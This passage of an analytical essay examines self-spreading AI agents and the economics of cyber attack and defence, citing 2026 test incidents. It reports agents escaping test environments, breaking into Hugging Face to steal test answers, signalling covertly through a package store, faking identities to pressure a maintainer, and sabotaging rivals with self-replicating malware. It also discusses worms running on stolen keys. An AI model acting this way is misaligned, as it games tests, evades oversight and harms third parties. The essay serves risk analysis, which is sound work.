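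Dividing a network into separate parts is more effective. If the wholesaler's office computers can't connect to its warehouse machines, a copy in the office has fewer targets, so R falls however capable the model is. The Toronto network was not divided this way.

### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. These agents did not spread by themselves, but they were no longer directed tools in the ordinary sense.

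The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known flaws into exploits, with some safeguards switched off. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agent broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

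OpenAI's technical report shows that the trouble had started in May, when its agents began using an internal store of software packages to communicate with one another, which nobody had intended. In early July they caused an outage in the store. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in its software to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. An unreleased research model did most of this, together with GPT-5.6 Sol.

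UK AISI had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times in 122 test runs. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open access to the internet and disabled some safety filters.

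OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests in early August, one of which ended in a break-in at a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). Some of Irregular's supposedly isolated test networks were also connected to the internet that summer, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article in a partisan outlet.

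These incidents show that an agent can choose a victim that no operator wanted. They don't show that an ordinary AI assistant would begin attacking companies, because people had started all of these agents and given them a hacking task. For the balance between attack and defence, it matters more that none of the agents is known to have set up a copy of its model on a victim's machine. The models stayed on computers that the testers or the AI companies controlled, so someone could switch them off, although OpenAI took about a week to find out that it needed to.

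Agents might also start copying themselves without anyone asking them to. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports on controlled tests in which competing Claude agents sabotaged one another and eventually resorted to self-replicating malware. This suggests that whether an agent spreads by itself depends partly on how it behaves under pressure, not only on what its user wants.

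### Agents that copy themselves but borrow a model

Attackers who run ARTEX on stolen AI access keys still keep the tool on their own machines. A self-spreading agent could use each stolen key to start another copy of itself. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using stolen keys to show that it could work without them, but they expect that a future worm could use stolen keys as well.

An agent that spreads by itself would not have to carry a model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist mainly of text files of about 50 kilobytes, which tell a model how to behave and what to remember. Files that small are easy to send without attracting notice, and the agent can run on almost any computer.

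An agent that runs on an AI company's model, using keys it finds, avoids the Toronto worm's two greatest obstacles, which are its size and its need for special chips. But every copy then depends on a company that can cancel its key or block its requests. If the company noticed the pattern, it could stop thousands of copies at once. An agent that switched to unmonitored open-weight models on rented or hijacked servers would be harder to stop. For an agent that relies on keys, R (the average number of new infections each copy causes) would depend on how many working keys each copy found before the company cancelled the one it was using.

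### The argument without an operator

An agent that spreads by itself doesn't need an operator for each attack. Someone may still have to build and release it, but that effort no longer limits the number of victims.

Defenders could also use an agent that spreads by itself. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws, and David Lie, a Toronto professor who commented on the paper before publication, says of the offensive and defensive uses that "they're mirrors of each other" (Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). But defenders may run such an agent only on their own networks, because the laws that stop the wholesaler from hacking back also forbid it to release a worm that repairs other people's computers. Somebody released such a worm, Welchia, in 2003. It removed another worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic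 disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help.

Defenders still have more money than attackers, but it gives them less of an advantage against an agent that spreads by itself. An attack is profitable when p × Y > C, where p is the chance that it works, Y is what a success yields and C is the cost of trying. The agent runs on its victims' computers, so each further victim costs the attacker almost nothing. A target can then be worth attacking even if it yields little and the attack rarely works.

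Security spending also protects only the organisations that pay for it, while R depends on everyone's security. Suppose each copy attacks 40 machines chosen at random. Half of all machines belong to careful owners, where an attempt has a 1% chance of success, and half to careless ones, where it has a 9% chance. R is then 2. If the careful owners made their machines impossible to enter, R would fall only to 1.8 and the agent would keep spreading. If the careless owners instead cut their risk from 9% to 3%, R would fall to 0.8 and the agent would die out. The wholesaler's neglect mainly hurts the wholesaler, its customers and its suppliers when the tool is directed, but a spreading agent would also use the wholesaler's machines to attack everyone else. Governments and large companies would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for small firms' security.

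Skilled defenders remain valuable, as the researcher who registered WannaCry's web address showed, but there may be too few of them. A few specialist firms could investigate the ten intrusions a week that ten operators cause, whereas in the example with R = 2, the agent captures 1,024 new machines in the tenth week alone. Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled attackers has kept attacks down. That shortage would no longer protect anyone, and the shortage of skilled defenders would be at its worst when everyone needed them.

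The law can still deter people from releasing an agent, but it can do little after the release, because arresting the person responsible doesn't stop the copies. If the agent doesn't rely on a central server, the police also can't stop it by seizing one. Guan and colleagues point out that AI companies' rules can't affect a worm that carries an open-weight model either.

Tabarrok observes that every attacker is also a defender. This does little to restrain a gang that picks its victims, but it is a stronger restraint when a tool spreads without an operator, because a worm may come back to the country that released it. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine and still caused severe damage around the world. A government that can get what it wants from a few chosen networks has good reason to prefer a tool that an operator directs, though the experts Halstead and Righetti surveyed disagreed widely about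 how willing states would be to release a worm.

Criminals who want money also have a practical reason for restraint. If collecting from each victim takes 100 hours, as in the earlier example, collecting from 2,047 would take one person about a hundred years. They could automate some of this, or demand payment from everyone and accept that few will pay. WannaCry demanded payment from everyone, and brought in very little ransom compared with the damage it caused. Neither reason would restrain someone who only wanted to cause damage.
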